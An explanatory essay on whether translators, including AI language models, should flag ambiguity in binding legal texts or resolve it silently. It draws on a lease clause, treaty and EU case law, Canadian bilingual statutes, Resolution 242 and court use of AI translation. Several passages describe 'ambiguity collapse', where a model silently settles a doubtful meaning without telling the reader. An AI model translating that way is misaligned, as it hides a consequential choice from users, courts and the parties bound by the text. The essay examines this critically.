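# Should AI translators flag ambiguity in binding legal texts or silently resolve it?

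## What ambiguity in a binding text is, and what a translator can do about it

A passage in a statute, treaty, regulation or contract is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, or readings, and neither its wording nor its context settles which applies. Within one language, the people bound by the passage can leave the ambiguity unresolved until a dispute requires a court to decide. A translator has to write something, however, and the second language may have no wording that allows the same readings. Large language models, the AI systems that now translate legal documents on request, face the same problem, and a user who reads only the target language cannot see how the model handled it.

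Take one line from a lease:

> The tenant shall pay for works and inspections approved by the landlord.

The words "approved by the landlord" may cover both "works" and "inspections", in which case the tenant pays only for approved works and approved inspections. Or they may cover only "inspections", in which case the tenant pays for all works and for approved inspections. If a contractor replaces the boiler without the landlord's approval, the tenant pays under the second reading but not under the first.

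English grammar does not settle whether a modifier placed after a list applies to the whole list or only to the last item. *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent, the Example in Barnhart* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, gives the example "men and women who are tall", where no rule of syntax determines whether the men have to be tall as well. Judges have read the same pattern both ways. In *Lockhart v. United States*, the US Supreme Court interpreted a statute that listed three kinds of sexual offence and ended "involving a minor or ward". The majority held that those last words modified only the last offence. The drafting commentary *Another Syntactic-Ambiguity Cautionary Tale (As If We Really Needed One)* approves of that result but deplores some of the reasoning. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a nearly unanimous Court started from the opposite presumption, that a modifier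 after a series normally applies to the whole series. Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, sides with Justice Alito, who agreed with the result but thought his colleagues were treating a loose tendency too much like a rule.

### The same clause in French

A French participle agrees in gender and number with what it describes. Under the rule in *Accord de l’adjectif avec des noms joints par et*, a guidance page from Quebec's official language office (OQLF), an adjective describing nouns of different genders takes the masculine plural, while one describing a single noun agrees with that noun alone. "Travaux" (works) is masculine and "inspections" is feminine. So "les travaux et les inspections approuvés" makes approval cover both nouns, because a masculine participle cannot describe "inspections" alone. "Les travaux et les inspections approuvées" limits approval to the inspections,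 and this one-letter difference decides who pays for the boiler.

This is a forced choice, meaning that the target language's grammar or vocabulary makes the translator pick a reading. The choice is forced only for a particular wording, so a translator can sometimes avoid it by rewording. If "réparations" (repairs), which is feminine, replaces "travaux", then both nouns are feminine, "approuvées" fits either reading, and the French is as ambiguous as the English. This changes the substance slightly, since repairs are a narrower class than works. The translator can also keep "travaux" and replace the participle that agrees with "ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur" (having received the landlord's approval), which has the same form whichever noun it describes.

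| French wording | Approval covers both | Approval covers only inspections |
|---|---|---|
| les travaux et les inspections approuvés | yes | no |
| les travaux et les inspections approuvées | no | yes |
| les réparations et les inspections approuvées | yes | yes |
| les travaux et les inspections ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur | yes | yes |
| les inspections et les travaux approuvés | yes | no; allows "all inspections plus approved works" instead |

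The last row shows a mistake that is easy to make. The OQLF advises writers to put the masculine noun next to the adjective, so a translator with good French style might well reverse the order of the nouns. The result is ambiguous, but one of its two readings is not in the English.

European Union law contains a real instance of the same mismatch. Matissen (2019), in *Coordination, ambiguity and divergence in legal acts of the European Union*, discusses the 1995 data protection directive, which gave people access to their data "without excessive delay or expense". "Excessive" may describe the delay alone, and then no expense at all is permissible. The French text has "sans délais ou frais excessifs", with the adjective at the other end, so that it may describe the expense alone. One English reading gives access free of charge, and no French reading does. The German text has a separate adjective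 for each noun and leaves nothing open. (All language versions of EU legislation are equally authoritative, so none of these is formally a translation of another.)

Grammar can also rule out some readings and leave others. In an EU regulation on drug precursors, a long list of products ends with "that are compounded in such a way that ...". In English, those words may describe the last-named substances, the last item in the list, or the entire list. The French participles are feminine plural, and the list contains masculine nouns, so they cannot describe the entire list, but the other two readings remain possible.

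The feminine "approuvées" rules out the other reading a little less firmly than the table suggests. Until the seventeenth century, French writers could make an adjective that described several nouns agree with only the nearest one, and some people now propose a return to the practice so that the feminine stays visible. The OQLF's *Accord de l’adjectif se rapportant à un doublet* discourages it, using an example with the same structure as the tenant clause: in "les électeurs et les électrices inscrites", a reader could conclude that only the women voters have to be registered. A lease drafted in ordinary modern French is unlikely to follow the older practice.

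### Words, structure and reference

The tenant clause is syntactically ambiguous. Every word is clear, but it is unclear how the words group together. Keyes and Gordon, in *Legislative Text*, contrast this with lexical ambiguity, where an individual word is unclear.

Syntactic ambiguity is common in legislation because legislation is full of lists. A Polish tax relief covers spending on "individual equipment, devices and technical tools" needed for rehabilitation, but it is unclear whether "individual" also applies to the devices and tools. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), written for people who draft EU legislation, warns against "public parks and hospitals" for the same reason and recommends repeating the adjective. Combining "and" and "or" can also create ambiguity. Matissen invents a rule under which an applicant must have EU citizenship or residence in a Member State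 and a job. An unemployed EU citizen qualifies if the job requirement applies only to residents, but not if it applies to every applicant.

The standard example of lexical ambiguity is a contract for the delivery of "chicken". The buyer said the word meant a young bird fit for broiling and frying, while the seller said it meant any bird of the genus that met the contract's terms on weight and quality. English speakers use the word in both senses. German "Huhn" covers both roasting birds and soup hens, so a translator who wrote "Huhn" would have produced natural German and given the seller's reading. Small words such as "or" can also be ambiguous. The former EC Treaty allowed the Court of Justice to impose "a lump sum or penalty payment" on a state that ignored a judgment, which could mean that the Court had to choose one or that it could impose both.

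Referential ambiguity arises when it is unclear who or what a word refers to. EU law lets a "judicial authority" issue a European Arrest Warrant but does not define the term, and different member states have designated courts, judges, prosecutors' offices and police boards. The tenant clause may also have this kind of ambiguity. If the building is sold between the approval and the bill, "the landlord" might be the old owner or the new one.

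### What is not ambiguity

Vagueness is closely related to ambiguity. A vague passage has one meaning with unclear limits, as in "reasonable time". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives "harmful" as an example of an ambiguous word, because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Its example of a vague word is "tall", which picks out one property but has no exact height at which it begins to apply. A word can be both, since a reader who has settled on emotional harm may still not know whether a given insult is bad enough to count.

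Gur-Arieh and her co-authors mostly treat vagueness and ambiguity together, because they are concerned with what people lose when a model settles either kind of doubt for them. The difference matters in translation. A vague term usually has a vague counterpart, and "délai raisonnable" leaves the limits about where "reasonable time" left them, as long as the translator does not write "thirty days". An ambiguous phrase stays intact only if the other language allows the same readings. A rough test for ambiguity is to try writing the rival meanings as separate sentences. This is easy with the tenant clause but not with "reasonable time", whose possible meanings lie on a sliding scale. "Judicial authority" is close to the border, though "a court or judge" and "any body with an official part in criminal justice" are distinct enough to count as two readings.

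General wording also differs from ambiguity because it has one meaning that covers many things, so a translator has nothing to choose between. "Inspections", for example, covers gas, electrical and fire inspections, and the tenant pays for each kind on the same terms.

A drafting error can leave a passage clear but wrong. If a lease refers the reader to clause 14 for the rent and the rent is in clause 15, the text has one meaning, which nobody intended. Ambiguity often results from careless drafting too, but when a cross-reference is wrong or a "not" is missing, the translator should tell the client about a probable mistake rather than present two readings.

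A translator's uncertainty can also come from not knowing a term. English leases use "dilapidations" for the disrepair that a tenant has to answer for, typically when the lease ends. A translator who does not know the term may hesitate between several renderings, and a language model may assign similar probabilities to each. This uncertainty reflects the translator's lack of knowledge, since an English property lawyer would find the word unambiguous.

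### Context and intention

Context resolves most possible double meanings. "Works" can mean a factory, as in "cement works", but no reader of the lease thinks the tenant has to pay for a factory, so the word is not ambiguous in that clause under the definition used here. Matissen calls such cases pseudo-ambiguities, and Gur-Arieh and her colleagues also set aside terms with several senses when one is clearly correct.

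The relevant context may be far from the ambiguous clause. If the lease's definitions section defines "Works" as works to which the landlord has consented in writing, the tenant pays only for approved works, whatever the grammar of the payment clause. If a later clause makes the tenant pay for emergency works "whether or not approved", that suggests the tenant pays for unapproved works in general, though less decisively, since the clause could also be an exception to a general rule. A translator who sees only the payment clause, perhaps because software has split the lease into segments, may find an ambiguity that the full document resolves.

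Some ambiguities, referential ones in particular, tend to stay hidden until an event exposes them. Anyone who looks can see that the tenant clause can be parsed in two ways. But the words "judicial authority" give a translator little reason to stop, and the doubt becomes pressing only when a police board signs a warrant and somebody challenges it.

Some ambiguity is deliberate. Negotiators who cannot agree may settle on words that each side can read its own way and leave the dispute for later. The Joint Practical Guide acknowledges that drafters insert ambiguous wording to get past problems in negotiation, but advises against this because the Court of Justice may interpret an unclear provision restrictively, which defeats the purpose. Other ambiguity is accidental, where the author intended one meaning and did not notice that the sentence had a second.

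The ambiguity in the tenant clause could be deliberate or accidental. The landlord's lawyer may have wanted the tenant to pay for everything, while the tenant's lawyer wanted the landlord to have a veto over all spending, and both agreed to a sentence that each could accept. Or someone may have typed it in a hurry. The wording would be the same in both cases, so a translator who has only the lease cannot tell which happened. Drafts, correspondence or a conversation with the author might show which it was.

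### The four responses

A translator who reaches the tenant clause can respond in four ways.

- Carrying across means wording the translation so that it allows the same readings as the source. The translator writes "les travaux et les inspections ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur" and leaves the French reader with the same doubt as the English one.
- A flag is a notice to the reader that a particular passage has more than one reading, saying what the readings are. The translator writes "approuvés" and adds a note that the English could also make the tenant pay for all works, approved or not.
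- A query puts the question to the author or client before the translation is finished. The translator asks the landlord's solicitor whether the tenant is to pay for works that the landlord has not approved.
- Silent resolution means translating one reading without telling anyone that another existed. The translator writes "approuvés", delivers the lease and mentions nothing.

A translator can combine these options, by carrying the ambiguity across and also flagging it, or by sending a query and falling back on a flag if no answer comes before the deadline. If the target language forces a choice between readings, the translator can't carry the ambiguity across unless a rewording avoids the choice. A query needs someone with the authority and time to reply. Translators inside the EU institutions have someone like this to ask. The Joint Practical Guide tells drafters that translators' comments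 can expose ambiguities in the original, and that the best remedy is often to change the original and not the translation. A translator working on a statute already in force has no such author to ask.

A translator can resolve an ambiguity silently without deciding to. A person who reads "approved by the landlord" as covering both nouns, and never notices the alternative, produces the same French as one who weighed both readings and kept quiet. The same is true of a language model. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's tendency to give a single meaning to a term that legitimately has several. They define it by the model's output, whether or not the model internally registered the other readings. Either way, the tenant receives the same French text, and how far it binds him depends on the translation's legal force.

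## What legal force a translation has, and how courts handle versions that differ

How a translator should treat the tenant clause depends on what legal status the French lease will have. The same sentence can bind the parties, inform a judge or only help a tenant read a foreign document, and its wording does not show which. Suppose the translator writes "approuvés" without comment, so that the French covers only approved works while the English leaves the point open.

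| Status of the translation | Who relies on it | What the hidden choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic text, equal to the source | Parties, officials and courts | It becomes part of the law or contract, and a court has to reconcile it with the other version |
| Contract version that yields to a prevailing language | The party who reads only that version | It guides that party's conduct until somebody compares the two |
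| Official translation without force | The public, and often lawyers and officials | It gives many readers one view of the law under an official name |
| Certified translation filed as evidence | The judge and the opposing side | The judge may decide the case without knowing that the original had a second reading |
| Convenience translation | Whoever asked for it | The reader acts on one reading and may later find that the source has the other |

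Authenticity does not depend on which version came first. Sosoni and Biel (2018) note in *EU Legal Culture and Translation* that judges at the EU's Court of Justice deliberate in French, yet only the judgment in the language of the case is authentic. When that language is German, the French text the judges discussed has no legal force.

Many bilingual contracts contain a clause under which one version, such as the English, prevails if the two conflict. This protects the parties less than it seems to, because "approuvés" matches one of the two readings of the English and so does not plainly conflict with it. The landlord can argue that the English governs and makes the tenant pay for all works. The tenant can answer that the versions do not conflict, and that the French, which both parties signed, shows how they understood the English.

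A certified translation comes with the translator's signed statement that it is complete and accurate. A translator who noticed only one reading of the clause could honestly sign that statement for either French version, so a judge can't tell from the certificate that the original is ambiguous.

### Treaties: Article 33 and the LaGrand case

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets rules for how states and courts interpret treaties. Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language, and courts apply it in four steps.

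1. It establishes which texts are authentic. Each language in which the parties authenticated the treaty has equal authority, unless they agreed that one text prevails. A version in any other language counts as authentic only if the treaty so provides or the parties so agree.
2. It presumes that the terms have the same meaning in every authentic text.
3. If a comparison discloses a difference, it applies the ordinary rules of interpretation in Articles 31 and 32. These start from the ordinary meaning of the words in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The court may turn to the drafting history to confirm that meaning, or to find one if the result is still ambiguous, obscure or absurd.
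4. If the difference remains, it adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

Article 33 contains no preference for the clearest text, the narrowest text or the meaning that all the texts share. The International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention, considered all three and left the choice to the courts, as Leung (2014) recounts in *The object of fidelity in translating multilingual legislation*. It worried, among other things, that a formal rule of comparison would imply that nobody could rely on a single text.

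The International Court of Justice used Article 33 in a death penalty case. Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national. The authorities had not told him of his right to contact his consulate. On 3 March 1999 the Court issued a provisional order that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution while the case was pending. The US Solicitor General wrote to the Supreme Court that such orders are not binding, the Supreme Court refused a stay, and Arizona executed LaGrand that day.

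Germany pursued the case, and the outcome depended partly on Article 41 of the Court's Statute, which is equally authentic in French and English. The French text gives the Court the power to "indiquer" which measures "doivent être prises" (must be taken). In the English text, the Court may "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", and the next paragraph calls them "the measures suggested". The United States relied on the English wording to argue that the Court could only make suggestions.

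The International Court of Justice (2001) called "indiquer" neutral but found "doivent" imperative. It noted that French had been the original language in 1920, so one could argue that "ought" meant "must", but it did not rest its decision on that. Because the two texts were "not in total harmony" and neither the Statute nor the UN Charter contained a rule for such cases, the Court applied the fourth step of Article 33 as customary law. The Statute's purpose is to let the Court settle disputes by binding decisions, and a state free to ignore a provisional order could destroy the rights in dispute before the judgment. The Court therefore held that provisional orders were binding, which it had never held before, according to its press release *LaGrand Case* (2001).

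The word "suggested" is left over from an earlier draft. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes proposed that the Court should be able to "ordonner" (order) measures. A drafting committee replaced this with "indiquer" and used "suggest" in the English. A League of Nations sub-committee later changed "suggest" to "indicate" in the first English paragraph to match the French, but left "measures suggested" in the second. The states that founded the present Court in 1945 adopted the article without discussing it. Almost eighty years after the sub-committee's oversight, US lawyers cited "suggested" as evidence of what the article meant.

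### The European Union: all versions together

The EU's rule dates from a dispute over a 1969 European Commission decision that let member states sell surplus butter at a reduced price to people on welfare. The German and Dutch versions required a coupon issued in the buyer's name. The French and Italian versions required only an "individualised" coupon, which could carry a number instead. Erich Stauder, who was entitled to the butter as a disabled war victim, objected to showing his name to a shopkeeper.

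In *Stauder* (1969), the European Court of Justice refused to consider one language version in isolation. It looked for the author's real intention and aim in the light of all four versions, and held that the most liberal interpretation must prevail if it was enough to achieve the decision's objectives. EU law did not require Stauder to be named, though a member state could still choose to name beneficiaries. According to the Commission, the versions differed because a committee had removed a requirement to show the buyer's identity, and whoever finalised the German and Dutch texts had overlooked the change.

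The *CILFIT* judgment (1982) turned this into a general duty. All language versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. This was demanding with the seven official languages of 1982 and became unrealistic with 24. In *Consorzio* (2021), the Court accepted that a national court of last instance need not examine every version, although it must bear in mind the divergences it knows about, especially those the parties have pointed out. Van der Jeught (2025), in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*, regrets that the Court left the duties of national judges so vague.

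He also collects cases in which people followed their own language version and lost. Hans Röser, a German winemaker, faced prosecution for adding concentrated must from Italian grapes to his young wine. The Court accepted that the German version of the regulation was unclear and could be read his way, but the English, French and Italian versions were unambiguous, and his obligations followed from them. Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer, had tied his calves with rope. The Dutch version of the rules prohibited chains, but other versions used a general word for a tether, so he had committed an offence.

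In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), by contrast, the Court held that authorities could not enforce a regulation against a Czech wine importer before its official publication in Czech, even if the importer could have learned of it in other ways. Readers may therefore lack the protection against a misleading translation that they have when a translation is missing.

### Canada: the meaning that both versions share

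Canadian federal statutes are equally authentic in English and French, and the courts look for a meaning the two versions share. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the method in *R. v. Daoust (C.) et al* (2004). A judge first asks whether the versions differ. If only one is ambiguous, the shared meaning is that of the clear version. If both or neither are ambiguous, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one. The judge then checks whether that meaning is consistent with Parliament's intent.

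Daoust and his co-accused, the owner and the manager of a pawn shop, had bought goods from an undercover officer, believing they were stolen. The English version of the laundering offence covered a list of acts and anyone who "otherwise deals with" the property. The French version had the same list but no equivalent of that phrase. Neither version was ambiguous, so the Court applied the narrower French one. It accepted, based on the legislative history, that the English version reflected what Parliament had wanted, but held that the statute's wording could not reasonably support that intent. Buying the goods was not on the list, so the two men kept their acquittals.

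An ambiguous version beside a clear one can have the opposite effect for an accused person. In a hit-and-run appeal before the Court of Appeal of Quebec, the appellant argued that the French version of the offence had an element that the English lacked. As in the tenant clause, the dispute was about how far a condition reached, here whether an injured person had to be present for the whole offence or only for the duty to offer help. The court said that if the French was really ambiguous, the reading that matched the only possible meaning of the English had to prevail.

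This gives the translator of an authentic text considerable power. If the tenant clause were in a Canadian statute and the French version used "approuvés", a judge would find the English ambiguous and the French clear. The shared meaning would be that the tenant pays only for approved works. The translator's unannounced choice would become law, unless evidence of Parliament's intent pointed the other way. Leung gives a similar example from Ireland, where schools must promote "Irish literature", which might mean literature in the Irish language or literature from Ireland. A commentator has suggested settling the matter by the Irish text, "litríocht na hÉireann", which means the literature of Ireland.

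The shared meaning rule is not absolute, and some scholars doubt that it explains what judges do. Leung describes a trade mark case in which the court rejected the shared meaning because it clashed with the neighbouring subsection. In another case, the court refused to exclude ministers from the English "officer", although the French "fonctionnaire" ordinarily meant a civil servant. Salembier, in *Rethinking the Interpretation of Bilingual Legislation*, traces discrepancies between the versions to drafting errors and concludes that the rule has no predictive value. Sullivan, writing in the *Ottawa Law Review*, criticises how *Daoust* formulates the rule and would give it a broader constitutional basis. She treats it as common ground that there cannot be one law for English speakers and another for French speakers.

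### Resolution 242

The best-known dispute over the translation of a grammatical article concerns UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously in November 1967, after the Six-Day War. One of its principles for peace is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version is "Retrait des forces armées israéliennes des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit". The English has no article before "territories", but the French "des" is most naturally read as a contraction of "de" and "les", which makes it "from the territories".

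Israel and its supporters read the clause as requiring withdrawal from some of the territories, with the extent to be negotiated by the parties. They point out that several governments pressed for "the" or "all the", and that the British sponsors kept the wording without either. The resolution also affirms each state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries", which they take to mean that the old lines could move. On this view, the English text should govern because the Council negotiated from a British draft in English, and "des" is only an idiomatic translation of the English wording.

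Arab governments and others read the clause as requiring withdrawal from all the territories. France's delegate told the Council after the vote that the French text was equally authentic and left no ambiguity. Supporters of this reading also rely on the preamble, which emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". They add that an English plural without an article often covers every member of a class, just as a warning to keep away from areas flooded in the storm applies to all the flooded areas.

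Translating the British draft into French required a choice between two readings, because French has no equally plain wording that preserves the ambiguity of the English. "De territoires occupés" would have favoured the Israeli reading, and "des territoires occupés" favours the Arab one.

The judicial methods do not settle the dispute. A resolution is not a treaty, so Article 33 applies at most by analogy, and each side can find an object and purpose in the text that suits it. Under the Canadian approach, if the English is ambiguous and the French is clear, the shared meaning would be full withdrawal. If the English clearly means "some", the versions conflict, and the narrower duty would normally prevail. The result therefore depends on whether the English is ambiguous, which is much of what the two sides dispute. No court has ruled on the clause. The International Court of Justice advised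 in 2024 that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, but it relied on the prohibition of acquiring territory by force and the right to self-determination.

### Whether courts will repair the choice anyway

Where judges compare many language versions, a translator's silent choice may be harmless, which is a good objection to flagging. The German and Dutch coupon clauses did not change the law in Stauder, and the Dutch word for chains did not change the law on calves. In a system with 24 versions, courts will usually reject one translator's reading in favour of the other 23, unless those translators all made the same choice.

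But a court can only resolve a difference between versions if someone notices it. Van der Jeught thinks national judges, who work mainly in their own language, are unlikely to detect every inconsistency, and his limited study of Dutch courts found no systematic approach. *Consorzio* leaves most of the work of finding differences to the parties. When there are only two versions, a court has no majority of versions to weigh against the translator's reading, and under the Canadian rule a clear translation of an ambiguous source may prevail because it is clear.

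A court's correction also comes late, and a reader who relied on one version often bears the consequences. The Dutch importer Heuschen & Schrouff made a customs declaration for rice paper that was correct under the Dutch version of a regulation and wrong under others. An Amsterdam court annulled the demand for payment because it did not think a trader should have to check customs rules in foreign languages. The European Court of Justice ruled against the company, and in parallel proceedings the EU courts confirmed that the company, given its professional experience, had been negligent. The Dutch court convicted Endendijk but imposed no fine, and legislators took another seven years to correct the Dutch text. The ruling that provisional orders are binding came more than two years after Walter LaGrand's death.

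Courts are least able to help a reader who has only the translation. A tenant who reads "approuvés" in a convenience translation may refuse to pay for the boiler and discover the other reading when the landlord sues. If the translator wrote "approuvées" instead, the tenant pays for unapproved works and never learns that there was anything to dispute, so no court compares the versions.

Van der Jeught expects AI to both reduce and add to discrepancies between versions. Software could have caught the Dutch chains during drafting by comparing the versions. But AI translation may also produce more discrepancies that are hidden because the versions seem to match, and these take people longer to find than they had planned for.

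### Courts that publish and receive AI translations

India's courts already produce translations of this kind on a large scale. By October 2026 the Allahabad High Court, which serves the state of Uttar Pradesh, had translated 100,000 judgments into Hindi with AI assistance and published them free on its website (LiveLaw, *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi*, 2026). Since March 2026 its translation policy has also covered all final judgments of three pages or more, in addition to those it marks for reporting (LawChakra, *Major Legal Reform*). The court also recruits people to vet the translations, and retired judicial officers, advocates and law graduates are eligible (Malhotra, *Call For Applications*, 2026).

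LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Launches Online Portal To Access Hindi Translations* (2023) reported that, when the court opened the portal, it said the Hindi texts were purely for personal information and not to be used for any legal or official purpose. The Delhi High Court puts a similar disclaimer on its Hindi judgments. As quoted by Bar and Bench, a legal news site, that disclaimer makes the English version authentic "for the purpose of execution and implementation".

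These disclaimers settle which text a court will enforce, but they do not help a Hindi reader find a doubtful passage. The Allahabad portal's stated aim was to make the public "aware of their rights and duties", and many of its readers use the Hindi because they cannot easily read the English. If an order allows two readings and the Hindi gives only one, these readers cannot easily check the English, even though they have been told not to rely on the translation. A vetter could catch the problem only by noticing the reading that the model left out.

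Official rules on AI translation mostly concern human checking. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, says that committees in the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee the use of AI tools to translate Supreme Court judgments into 18 Indian languages. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for its district courts requires a qualified translator or the judge to verify an AI translation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is less strict about some uses, and its recitals give translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task, which can take a system out of the Act's high-risk category. Cost will lead more courts to use AI translation. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI translators to save money, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid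 to save money*.

AI translations also reach courts as evidence, sometimes without disclosure. In *AA v SOSHD*, an asylum appeal that the UK's First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026, a witness had written a letter certifying that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. He first said his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", which a chatbot had evidently added. The witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. Lee (2026), a barrister, quotes the judge's regret that the tribunal had to discover this for itself, although the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter.

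The daughter's comparison was the judge's only check on the English. If she read an ambiguous Arabic phrase the same way as ChatGPT, neither she nor the judge would have had reason to question the translation. Nobody argued that the use of AI reduced the letter's weight, so the tribunal did not have to decide how far a judge can rely on such a translation.

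## Whether a translator may choose the meaning

Scholars of legal translation mostly agree that a translator has no authority to resolve an ambiguity in a binding text. Their argument, applied to the tenant clause, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The clause has two readings, and neither its wording nor its context settles which applies.
2. The readings give the tenant different duties, since he pays for the unapproved boiler under one and not under the other.
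3. Only the landlord and the tenant, by agreement, or a court, by judgment, may decide which duty he has.
4. A translator who writes "approuvés" without comment makes that decision for everyone who relies on the French.
5. Therefore the translator should not write "approuvés" without disclosing the other reading.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about who may decide. A judge and a law professor may interpret the clause by the same method and reach the same result, yet only the judge's interpretation binds the tenant, because of the judge's office. *What's so Special about Legal Translation?* (Harvey, 2002) notes that few other specialised fields have an official body that settles disputes about what a text means. A translator who settles such a dispute is doing the work of the legislature, the parties or the court without having been appointed to do it.

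*Legal Interpretation in Legal Translation?* (2024), a paper from the University of Warsaw, accepts that a translator may be competent to choose among the possible meanings of an unclear legal text. It still concludes that choosing is not the translator's role, because the translator stands between the author and the reader.

The argument is strongest for authentic texts, where a silent choice can change the tenant's duty, as it could under the Canadian rule on shared meaning. With a convenience translation, the English lease alone determines what the tenant owes, so a translator who writes "approuvés" has not taken a decision away from a court. But the choice does change what the tenant believes he owes, because he asked what the lease says and received an answer more definite than the lease itself.

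That complaint is about honesty rather than authority, and it is easier to answer. A tenant who asks only for the gist has agreed to lose some detail, but the landlord can't agree on the tenant's behalf to lose one of the readings of a lease in the French version they will both sign.

### Understanding a text and settling a doubt

A common objection is that all translation involves interpretation, so a rule against interpreting seems to prohibit translation itself. Nobody can translate "works" in the lease, for example, without deciding that it does not mean a factory. Harvey reports this objection and partly shares it, since he thinks the rule ties translators to literal wording and makes their work worse. He also cites Gémar, another scholar of legal translation, who would train legal translators to interpret texts before anything else.

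The objection conflates two senses of "interpretation". In the wide sense, interpreting a sentence means understanding it. In the narrow sense, which lawyers usually intend, it means resolving a doubt about what the sentence means. Polish has a separate word, "wykładnia", for construing the law, and Kusik (2025) uses it to say that legal translation does not aim at interpretation of that kind. A translator who rules out the factory is interpreting the lease only in the wide sense, because the context leaves no doubt, whereas picking "approuvés" is interpretation in the narrow sense because it settles a doubt that the context left open.

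Šarcevic describes the accepted rule similarly in *Legal Translation and Translation Theory*. Translators must understand what the source means, but it is not their job to interpret it "in the legal sense." They convey what it says, even if they believe it should say something else.

Preserving an ambiguity takes some legal judgement too. As Harvey points out, a translator has to interpret the text to identify an ambiguity, decide that it is deliberate and choose to keep it. Before writing "ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur", the translator has worked out both readings and checked that nothing else in the lease excludes one of them. If that check is wrong, the parties and the court still have the question they would have had in English, whereas a wrong silent choice removes it.

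Harvey would let translators with a solid grounding in law interpret more freely, provided the judge has the final word. This condition concedes most of what the authority argument depends on. A judge who reads only the French can't settle an ambiguity that is missing from the French text.

### Ambiguities that nobody intended

Negotiators sometimes agree to leave a term ambiguous, and a translator who resolves it undoes that agreement. Harvey also mentions contract terms that one party left uncertain in order to exploit them later. A translator who resolves one of these prevents that party from exploiting it.

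Bad drafting probably causes most ambiguity in legislation. If a landlord's lawyer meant one thing but wrote a sentence that could also mean another, reproducing the mistake in French may seem pedantic. A translator who writes what the lawyer meant would seem to be helping everyone.

But the tenant agreed to the sentence, not to the lawyer's intention, and may have understood it the other way. Even a known intention does not always prevail. In *Daoust*, the Canadian Supreme Court accepted that Parliament had wanted the wider offence and still held it to the narrower wording. And a translator usually does not know the intention. *Free vs. Faithful* (Hjort-Pedersen, 2016), a study of how 13 lawyers and 14 translators in Denmark think about legal translation, quotes one translator who was asked about an unclear passage in a law report. The translator said it was hard to tell whether the drafters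 had meant it to be unclear, "and then I try to reproduce the ambiguity or vagueness".

An ambiguity that looks accidental is a good reason to send a query, because the author may be glad to correct the original. Harvey leaves open whether a translator may explain an ambiguity that seems unintentional. The authority argument is no objection to explaining it, since a translator who explains both readings has not chosen either.

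### Ambiguities that nobody has noticed

Some ambiguities appear only when somebody applies the text to an event, such as the sale that makes "the landlord" unclear. If French required different words for the old owner and the new one, the translator would pick one without knowing there was a choice. Judges and lawyers do see the ambiguity, but they can't rewrite the text to remove it.

No translator can foresee every sale, fire and insolvency, so the duty to disclose can only cover ambiguities that a careful translator would notice. This limits the authority argument, but it doesn't excuse silence about the clause on works and inspections, because both readings are visible in the text.

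Unnoticed ambiguities also give translators a reason to stay close to the original wording. Hjort-Pedersen suggests this as a default, because the reader can then resolve the ambiguity. Under some American guidance, translators should not even change the length of sentences, in case they impose an interpretation. But a literal translation can still select one reading, as "Les travaux et les inspections approuvés" and "Huhn" for "chicken" both do.

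### Translators who help to write the law

In some places translators have authority over meaning. French-speaking translators of Canadian federal legislation work alongside the English-speaking drafters as co-drafters, and Switzerland has its own methods of co-drafting. Šarcevic says the rule against interpreting is being challenged in such places. A co-drafter owes fidelity to the "single instrument" (all the language versions taken together as one law), and so has less reason to follow the exact wording of any one version.

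If the tenant clause appeared in a draft statute, a French co-drafter could ask the English drafter which reading the government wanted, and the two could rewrite both versions. This is consistent with the authority argument, because the co-drafter works for the legislature and they make the choice openly. It does not permit a co-drafter to insert a reading that the other drafters have not seen.

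Šarcevic also ranks the aims of such a translation, putting equal intent first, equal legal effect second and equal meaning third. For most clauses, this ranking lets a co-drafter depart from the English. But if the negotiators' shared intent was to leave a point open, equal intent requires the French version to leave it open too.

An AI model could take part in this process if a drafting office used it and the office's staff reviewed its drafts. A model that translates a signed lease for a tenant is in the same position as an ordinary translator, because neither party has asked it to amend the lease.

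### Readability and faithfulness

Clients pay for a text they can use, and usability matters especially in law because ordinary people must obey texts they may find very hard to read, and ignorance of the law is no excuse. Harvey observes that people rarely complain about the language of nuclear physicists, who don't impose duties on them. US constitutional law has a related principle of fair notice. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) explains that people need adequate notice of what the law requires so that they can conform to it. If a translation is so stiff that a tenant stops reading halfway through, the tenant has not had notice of the rest.

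Specialists disagree about how stiff a legal translation may be. Šarcevic cites one lawyer who demands absolute literalness for legislation but would translate judgments more freely. By contrast, Pescatore, a former judge at the European Court of Justice, thinks the ideal EU translation reads as if it were originally written in the target language.

The Danish lawyers in Hjort-Pedersen's study preferred a close translation for court use or certification, and a freer one, with some explanation, for clients. The translators nearly always preferred a close one. One reason was that a lawyer who orders a translation for information may later want it certified, and one translator concluded that every translation should be fit for certification from the start. The sample is small and comes from three earlier studies, two of them master's theses, but the reasons have little to do with Danish law.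 A French lease translated for a tenant's information could just as easily be attached to a claim form later.

Some of the lawyers compared several English translations of the same Danish law report. One version stated who had done what where the Danish left it implicit. One lawyer liked this because it would help a foreign client. Another worried that it left them "a little more unsure of who said what", the Danish courts or the translator.

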